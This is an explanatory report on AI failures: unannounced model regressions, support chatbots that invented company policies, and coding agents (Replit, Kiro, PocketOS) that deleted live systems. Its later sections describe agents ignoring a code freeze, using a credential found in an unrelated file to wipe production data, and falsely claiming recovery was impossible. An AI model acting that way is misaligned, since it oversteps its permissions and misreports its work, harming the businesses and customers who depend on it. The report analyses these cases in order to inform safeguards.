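Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual feedback. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. According to the notices collected in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that it had identified the causes. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim that customers can hardly check.

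### Later investigations

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that a team spent a week investigating and found no single large cause. The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a sampling fault that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the change came from how people used Codex, since more sessions ran long enough to need compaction. The inquiry missed a separate fault, which the developer johnzfitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to a release of 1 October 2025 and reported on 8 January 2026, more than two months after the inquiry had ended.

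Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to a similar inquiry the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces them to three changes in the product, none of which touched the model itself:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Users had complained that the program appeared to freeze, and tests had shown only slightly lower quality.
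- On 26 March, it released code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

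Outsiders documented the decline. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

In the oddest case, which was harmless, OpenAI's models began to use goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A reward signal for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The tendency then spread to answers without the personality,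 probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training examples. OpenAI withdrew the personality and the signal in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same tendency. The same mechanism could have changed companies' decisions if the signal had favoured, for example, optimistic estimates.

In August 2026, ChatGPT gave some users a different model from the one they had selected. *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026) includes one user's record of a 23 August request for GPT-5.6 that GPT-5.5-mini, a smaller model, answered without any notice. Another user wrote in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) that the screen still named GPT-5.6. According to a subscriber in the forum thread *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, OpenAI acknowledged that the fault had affected about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes,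 and fixed it. Subscribers in the thread also reported that ChatGPT ignored files and left work unfinished, though these problems may have had other causes.

Providers do not always publish an explanation. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI notice from May 2026 that mentions only reports of the model "performing worse for some users". IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that in August some customers using GPT-5.6 Terra received incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours, including through the API, the interface companies' own software uses.

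### Why the checks missed them

| Change | Checks before release | What exposed it | Time until reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Test sets, small user trial, expert testers | Users and early monitoring | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Benchmarks, spot checks, release to a small group | Users | 30 days |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Internal tests | Users | 34 days |
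| Claude Code: reasoning cleared every turn | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limits | Several weeks of internal testing | Broader tests during the inquiry | 4 days |

For Anthropic's server fault, the table shows the company's usual checks and the time until it deployed the first fix. The fix did not reach every cloud platform until 18 September.

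A fault in a small share of requests barely shows in an average score. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points by chance from one set of questions to another. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests could lower the score by at most 0.8 points.

Providers had also tested something slightly different from what customers used. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's staff used other builds of Claude Code, and the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. During the Codex inquiry in October 2025, OpenAI had moved all its employees to the customers' set-up. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, and to introduce broader tests and gradual releases for changes that might lower quality.

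### Version pinning and its limits

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of using a general name that the provider can redirect to its latest release. It lets a company try a new version on its own tasks before switching, and protects against retraining of the kind that changed GPT-4o. Companies that call a model directly through the API also avoid changes to a provider's products, such as the Claude Code changes of spring 2026, which did not affect Anthropic's API.

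Pinning a model version does not keep the serving system from changing. Anthropic says that it does not change a released model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without changing the version number. But as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, a faulty upgrade of its serving software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Where a customer buys access can matter more than the version. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

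A provider can also override a customer's choice of model. Anthropic says in its release notes for Claude Code that it moved saved selections of Fable 5.1 to the general name "fable". It did this immediately for individual subscribers and with the organisation's permission on business plans. Users could switch back.

Eventually the provider retires the old version. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026 despite users' petitions, the news site TokenFeed reported. A company that has stayed on one version for a year must then accept a year's changes at once. A company that upgrades often may miss a habit like the goblins, which can grow a little with each release and never stand out against the previous version. Rerunning a fixed set of the company's own tasks and keeping the oldest results for comparison would help in both cases.

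### The case for frequent updates

Providers have good reasons to change their models. Anthropic changed the reasoning effort in Claude Code in response to a real complaint, and the thumbs-down signal behind the GPT-4o update usually does indicate a problem. Newer models are also better at useful work. When Anthropic gave both models the code change whose bug had cleared Claude's reasoning, with the surrounding code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Changes to how a model is served often make it cheaper or faster to run, and Anthropic makes them regularly, according to its notice in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025).

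OpenAI also argues that testing will never catch every problem and that some appear only in real use. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for gradual releases and quick reversals than for changing a model without notice. Notice also has limits. Anthropic explained the lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default until the company reversed it.

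### One change, many companies

One update reaches everyone who uses the same product or unpinned model, often within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality when the flattering version of GPT-4o appeared. Suppose twenty insurers use one model to read claims, and an update makes it interpret a flood clause more strictly. All twenty start rejecting valid claims in the same week, and each sees only a rise in its own rejections. If each insurer employed its own readers, a misreading would probably affect only one office.

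Using a second provider gives some protection, because a misconfigured server at Anthropic does not affect OpenAI's models. But providers may share suppliers. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reported that all three had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Microsoft's Azure cloud was also failing, which led to speculation about a common cause.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found substantially higher agreement between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Some agreement is expected because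 certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But as companies move to better models, the fewer mistakes that remain may increasingly be the same from one company to the next.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they move together perfectly, averaged 0.77. If three forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between each pair, and no forecast leans consistently too high or too low, the variance of the error in their average is

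$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}\,\sigma^2$$

At a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models reduces the variance by only 15%. At 0.2, which earlier research cited in the study gives as typical for people, the reduction would be 53%. The comparison with people is loose, because the human figure comes from other work and an unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. The result held when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data.

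These findings weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. A checker from a different provider would probably detect Thai characters in an English letter or a sudden run of broken code. It is less likely to detect an error it would have made itself, such as misreading an insurance clause.

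## Support chatbots that invented company policy

A support chatbot that only writes text can't issue a refund or delete a file, but it can still cost its owner money because customers act on its answers. The case lawyers cite most often began in 2022 with two plane tickets.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement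 fares" in that answer linked to the airline's real policy, which excluded claims made after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt then bought a full-price ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

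The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument, though many later accounts attribute it to the airline itself. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

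Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers wrote that the airline had given no reason why customers should trust one page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. The airline's remaining defence relied on its contract terms, but it never submitted them, so the tribunal could not decide whether they would have helped.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges, so the airline in effect had to honour a policy it did not have. The damages should have been $670.88, but the tribunal made two $10 arithmetic errors. By April 2024 the chatbot was no longer on the airline's website, VKTR reported.

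Moffatt v. Air Canada is an early case with thin evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and neither side explained how the chatbot worked. An Air Canada spokesperson quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* said the company developed it before generative AI became available. Chatbots of that generation mostly select from answers that people have written, so the most likely cause of the wrong answer is a faulty or outdated script. Some later accounts, such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), still treat the answer as an AI fabrication. The decision is good evidence of who pays when a chatbot is wrong, but it doesn't show that language models invent policies.

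### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, a language model invented a policy at Anysphere, the US company behind the coding assistant Cursor. Programmers found that logging in on one computer ended their session on another. When one of them emailed customer support, an AI system named "Sam" replied that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule.

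The reply was convincing enough that the customer did not suspect an AI had written it. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), other users took the customer's Reddit post as official confirmation of a new policy, and the rule upset people who routinely work on several machines. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

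Customers believed the false rule was real and exposed it by complaining in public. The complaints reached Michael Truell, a co-founder, who wrote on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy, that customers could use several machines, and that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot". The company traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure and refunded the customer who had first complained. It also began to label AI-written support replies, eWeek reported.

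If the customer had accepted the email and bought a second subscription, the company might never have learned of the error. The exchange would have looked like a success in a support department's usual figures, such as response times and number of closed cases.

### Why a model invents a policy

Developers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. PYMNTS uses a narrower term, "confabulation", for cases where a system lacks the answer and makes up a plausible one.

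A language model's training text includes the terms and help pages of thousands of companies. The model is much more likely to state a company's own rule if that rule is in the context, but without it the model tends to write something that follows the general pattern of such policies. It generates text in the same way in both cases, so an invented rule can be as fluent and definite as a real one.

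A recent technical fault caused Cursor's logouts, but the support bot probably did not have this information in its context. When the customer asked for a reason, the bot gave a typical one. Many subscription services limit the number of devices, and they often justify the limit as a security measure.

An unusual policy carries a similar risk even when the model has been given the text. Suppose a hotel chain allows free cancellation until seven days before arrival, while most hotels allow it until the day before. In a long conversation with a guest, the model may state the common rule instead of the chain's. A chain with ordinary rules would be much less likely to notice the problem, because the model's guesses would usually be right. It might discover the guessing only after it changed a rule and the chatbot kept giving the old answer.

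Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem of invented policies, because an invented rule may be the model's most probable answer. In that case, a customer who asks twice is likely to get the same rule both times and take the second answer as confirmation.

### Answering from the company's documents

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant company documents and adds them to the model's context before it answers. The company first splits its documents into short passages. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program stores these in a vector database. When a customer asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and compares it with each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

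$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is the embedding of the passage. The result is close to 1 when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The program copies the few highest-scoring passages into the context and instructs the model to answer only from them.

This deals directly with the missing rule and lets the company change a policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. But a passage can be similar to the question because it covers the same subject, without containing the answer. A program that always copies the five closest passages will do so even when none of them helps, and the model must then detect that the answer is missing.

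The chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic, invented qualifications for the clinic's two managing directors, television personalities known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot answered visitors' questions and offered them appointments. The clinic told a court that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own material, such as website texts and frequently asked questions, stored in a vector database. Both sides agreed that these texts contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. On 3 April 2025, the chatbot was asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and said yes, although neither had completed any specialist training. In reply to two follow-up questions, it also called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany.

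The court did not establish what caused the answers. In the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW obtained, it noted that the website had at some point advertised other doctors at the clinic as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. A search on the visitor's question could well have found those passages alongside the directors' profiles, and the model could have combined them. The search probably would not have found a statement that the directors were not specialists, since businesses rarely publish which qualifications their staff lack.

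After a warning letter from the association, the clinic switched the chatbot off. The clinic then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. These measures stopped the false claims, but the filter presumably also prevents the chatbot from identifying actual specialists.

Retrieval can also fail when documents are out of date or contradict each other, as Air Canada's chatbot and webpage did. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* notes that a chatbot can also describe a policy correctly but apply it wrongly to a particular customer.

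The number of errors that remain depends heavily on how many questions the documents fail to cover. Suppose a chatbot receives 40,000 questions a month and always answers correctly when the documents contain the answer. If 5% of the questions fall outside the documents, and the chatbot invents an answer to one in five of those, it will give 400 made-up answers a month, an overall error rate of only 1%. A test could miss these errors if staff wrote the questions by reading the documents, because the documents would then answer every question. A better test would include questions from real customers and some that the chatbot should decline. Unless the company monitors the chatbot's answers for claims that its documents don't support, customers will probably find the errors first.

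### Liability after Moffatt

Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system's advice when you know such systems can be unreliable, a question the Moffatt decision had left open. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm addressed a similar argument in the Aesthetify case. The clinic had claimed that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court found no basis for this and thought many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

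The clinic also argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers, because it worked autonomously by calculating probabilities. The court held that the clinic had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could set limits on it, which made the answers the clinic's own commercial conduct. The court took the quick repair as proof of this control. A fault that is easy to repair may still be hard to foresee, but the court had a stronger argument that this one was foreseeable. People considering cosmetic procedures were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the clinic itself advertised the specialist titles of other staff.

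The court prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and ordered the clinic to pay the €260 cost of the warning letter, which the clinic had refused to pay. It did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

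CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a Chinese ruling that may show a limit to the principle. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise of its own, that the chatbot's promise did not express its provider's intentions, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. It also found that the provider had displayed prominent warnings and taken the usual measures to improve accuracy, and that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

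The courts in Hamm and Hangzhou disagreed about how far people may trust a chatbot, but they were ruling on very different facts. Moffatt and the clinic's visitors each asked a business about its own fares or doctors, information the business had and could check in advance. Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about an institution unconnected with its provider. The cases also differed on warnings. The clinic relied on the public's general knowledge of AI rather than on a notice beside the chat window, so the Hamm ruling does not settle how much a prominent notice would protect a company.

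However, running a general service does not always protect a provider. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich prohibited Google from making false claims about a business, including that the business was involved in fraud schemes (LG München I, 2026). The judges treated Google's AI-generated summaries as its own content, unlike ordinary search results (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

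DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) had found no comparable US decision on a company's chatbot by June 2026. A California law passed in 2025 prevents companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The law firm sees a possible trend towards strict liability, under which a company would be liable for its chatbot's false statements however careful it had been. Moffatt did not impose strict liability, since Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, and the airline had offered little evidence that it had taken any.

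## Coding agents that deleted live systems

Unlike a support chatbot, a coding agent writes and runs software, often with the same access as the engineer who started it. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, businesses lost live data or a live service after letting a coding agent make changes.

Software teams normally keep several copies of a system. Customers use the live copy, called production, and engineers test changes on development or staging copies. Deleting a broken test copy and building a new one is an ordinary repair, and often the quickest. Doing the same to the live copy interrupts the service for customers and may destroy their data.

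### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, spent nine days testing Replit, a platform where an agent builds software from users' descriptions. He asked the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. By the eighth day he was complaining of unrequested changes and made-up data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to do nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

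During the freeze, the agent's queries to the database came back empty. The agent then ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. A hired developer would normally have reported the empty results and waited. At the time, Replit used a single database for testing and live data, but Lemkin had assumed that the test version of his app had its own database.

Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day and asked the agent about it. The agent confirmed that it had deleted the database during the freeze. It also said that rollback, Replit's function for returning a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin recovered everything. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it probably made up a plausible answer, as Cursor's support bot had done three months earlier. Lemkin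 told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published his full prompts or the whole sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check what was in the agent's context when it ran the commands. The Stack also noted that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback, and that "production" was a grand word for a project Lemkin had built in days to try out a tool. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in development, and called this unacceptable.

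### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells and also uses itself. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the Financial Times that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and that the agent concluded it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed, according to four people familiar with the matter. One AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, but neither the newspaper's sources nor Amazon explained what the issue was.

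The damage was small. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Amazon called it brief and said that no customer had enquired about it. By comparison, an AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many customers' apps offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon has not described how its staff noticed the fault or restored the service, and it has not published its internal postmortem. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

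Rosner-Uddin's sources also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small US company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

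The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request naming the volume, and Railway's system deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and Railway's backups of it.

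Crane noticed almost at once and wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. On Sunday, Crane reported that Cooper had personally stepped in and that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

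Accounts of the agent's task differ. Crane describes a routine staging job during which the credential problem came up, whereas some press reports describe the credential problem as the job itself. An agent told to repair credentials would have had more reason to look for them. Jacobs wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was running the agent against live infrastructure and not strictly in a test environment. Both versions may be partly right, since an agent working on staging files can still reach a token for the live system. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (*Gone in 9 seconds*, Information Age).

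Accounts also differ on how much data came back. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The accounts of a fuller recovery are much more likely to be correct, because Techzine's version matches Crane's first post, which he wrote before Sunday's recovery. The rental firms still lost a weekend's normal work.

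### A small obstacle and a drastic repair

The agents at Replit and PocketOS met minor obstacles. Replit's agent ran a query that returned nothing, and PocketOS's agent had a login fail. A one-line message to the user would have resolved either problem, but both agents took a destructive action that their access happened to allow, without asking first. Less is known about the obstacle Kiro met, but Kiro chose a similar repair, deleting and recreating an environment.

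The habit probably comes from the code and advice that language models learn from, much of which concerns disposable systems where a clean restart is often the right answer. An agent working on a live system has to recognise that this no longer applies. Abdelwahab argues that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when Railway's interface treats them alike, but that an agent often doesn't know this or misunderstands the difference.

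An agent that wipes and rebuilds a test database twenty times saves its user some trouble each time, so its owner has little chance of noticing the habit before it causes harm. If the twenty-first database is live, deleting it is still normal compared with the agent's past behaviour, although it goes against the owner's intent.

Conventional alerts do not help much either, because they respond to errors. Railway's system, for example, received a valid token and a valid request and handled both correctly. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) classes the Replit deletion as an irreversible action outside the agent's declared scope, and argues that alerts miss such actions because detecting one requires understanding what the agent did.

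### Why the written instructions did not hold

Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's rules were text in the agents' contexts. Such text changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, usually by a lot, but it doesn't make any action impossible. Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall, quoted by TechTarget, calls AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". If the agent's database account has read-only access, however, the database will reject a deletion whatever led the agent to request it.

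High volume makes rare failures likely, as it did with the parcel company's refunds. An agent that breaks a no-deletion rule in one session out of 10,000 would break it about five times in 50,000 sessions, and a single violation can delete a database.

The agent must also recognise that a rule applies. At PocketOS, the rule closest to the case began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway, not a git command. Anyone who understood the rule's purpose would have extended it to databases, but its wording did not cover them. Another rule prohibited guessing. That rule works only if the model can tell that it is guessing, and an agent that believes a volume is part of staging has no particular reason to check.

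In long sessions, an agent may also lose a rule when the program around it shortens its context, as the compaction experiments showed. This could have happened to Lemkin, who worked with Replit for more than 100 hours according to SaaStr, but the published record isn't enough to confirm it. It is clearer that he gave his eleven warnings because the agent kept making changes, and that Replit offered him no setting that would have enforced a freeze.

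Vendors' built-in safeguards can also fail. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live environments. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to limit an agent to planning. A user had told the agent not to run anything, and the agent confirmed the instruction and then ran more commands.

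### Why a "confession" explains nothing

After each deletion, the user asked the agent why it had done it, and the answer became the most quoted part of the story. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented this answer as the agent "on the record, in writing".

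When a model is asked to explain the damage it caused, it writes its answer the same way it writes any other text. Its context holds the rules, the commands it ran, news of the damage and an angry question. The most probable continuation is an apology that matches each rule to a violation, because people in that position write such apologies. "Panicked" is common in human accounts of mistakes, and nothing suggests that the word describes anything that happened in the model.

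A user can check the conversation to see whether the agents were right that nobody had asked for a deletion, but there is no such record for checking what they wrote about their motives. The Replit agent was also unreliable about its own situation, since it wrongly reported in the same exchange that recovery was impossible.

Repeating the situation would give better evidence. PocketOS could rebuild the staging task with dummy data and a harmless token, run the agent 100 times, and count the deletions. It could then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or the presence of the token. If rewording the git rule to cover databases cut the deletions from eight to none, the company would learn more from that than from any explanation the agent writes. Text that an agent wrote before it acted is also more useful than a later apology, though it too may leave out what influenced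 the choice.

### AI error or access control?

Amazon attributed the Kiro incident to user error. It said that a misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The newspaper's sources attributed the incident mainly to the agent's choice, though they also mentioned permissions. Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same access, and that the engineers had not obtained approval from a second person, which such changes normally require.

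One way to test Amazon's explanation is to compare the agent with a plain script that had the same role. The script would have followed the steps its author wrote, so it would have deleted the environment only if somebody had included that step or pointed the script at the wrong system.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an example of the second mistake. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the live one, including years of course data. A script with the same wrong information would also have erased it, so "user error" fits this case fairly well. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He also blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the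 changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Amazon is right that the same incident could happen without AI, since engineers sometimes delete live systems by accident. But an engineer in Kiro's place who knew that customers were using Cost Explorer would probably have looked for a smaller repair, or at least told a colleague before starting one that could last for hours. To show that AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that the incident was about as likely without AI.

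The chance of damage on one task is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{damage}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{nothing stops it})$$

Suppose that, in 100,000 tasks each, an agent tries to delete a live system 20 times and engineers try once, and that both hold a role that allows the deletion. Correcting the role would prevent all of these deletions. On these invented numbers, Amazon would be right about the repair but wrong about the cause, because the agent made a long-standing weakness twenty times more likely to result in a deletion. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates with that statement.

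Amazon's defence also doesn't explain what the engineer did. The company says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user changes the setting, so the engineer had either turned off these requests or approved the deletion. If the engineer read a plan to delete the environment and agreed to it, the decision was largely a human one, but if Kiro went ahead alone, the sources' description is more accurate. The unpublished postmortem presumably explains which happened.

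In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one incident had involved an AI tool but that the cause was unrelated to AI. By its own account, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Few people would call that unrelated to AI, even if the engineer should have checked the advice and the company's systems should have limited the effect. According to Nolan, internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that Amazon deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents.

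The other two cases are clearer. A script would not have deleted the database after an empty query unless someone had programmed it to, and a hired developer with eleven written orders to change nothing would hardly have done so either. At PocketOS, a script would have stopped when its login failed, because it could not have searched other files for a token. A hurried engineer might have used a token they found, but many would have considered it off limits because it was meant for something else. In both cases, the agent chose the action that caused the damage, and could take it because it had too much access.

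### What each remedy would have prevented

All three companies or their suppliers made changes after the incidents, and Crane published a list of demands for the industry. The table compares the main remedies with the incidents.

| Remedy | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live data | Would have prevented the loss | Unclear | A staging environment existed, but the token reached beyond it |
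| A second person approves live changes | Would have prevented it, if enforced | Would probably have prevented it | No effect unless Railway enforced it |
| Narrow credentials | Would have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it | Would have prevented it, if limited by action |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Not needed, since rollback worked | No data loss reported | Would have shortened the disruption, if PocketOS could reach them |
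| Delayed deletion | Would have helped only if it covered records | Might have shortened the outage | Would have allowed an immediate undo |

Replit began separating test and live databases within days. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can examine it only through a read-only copy. However, when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted table, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

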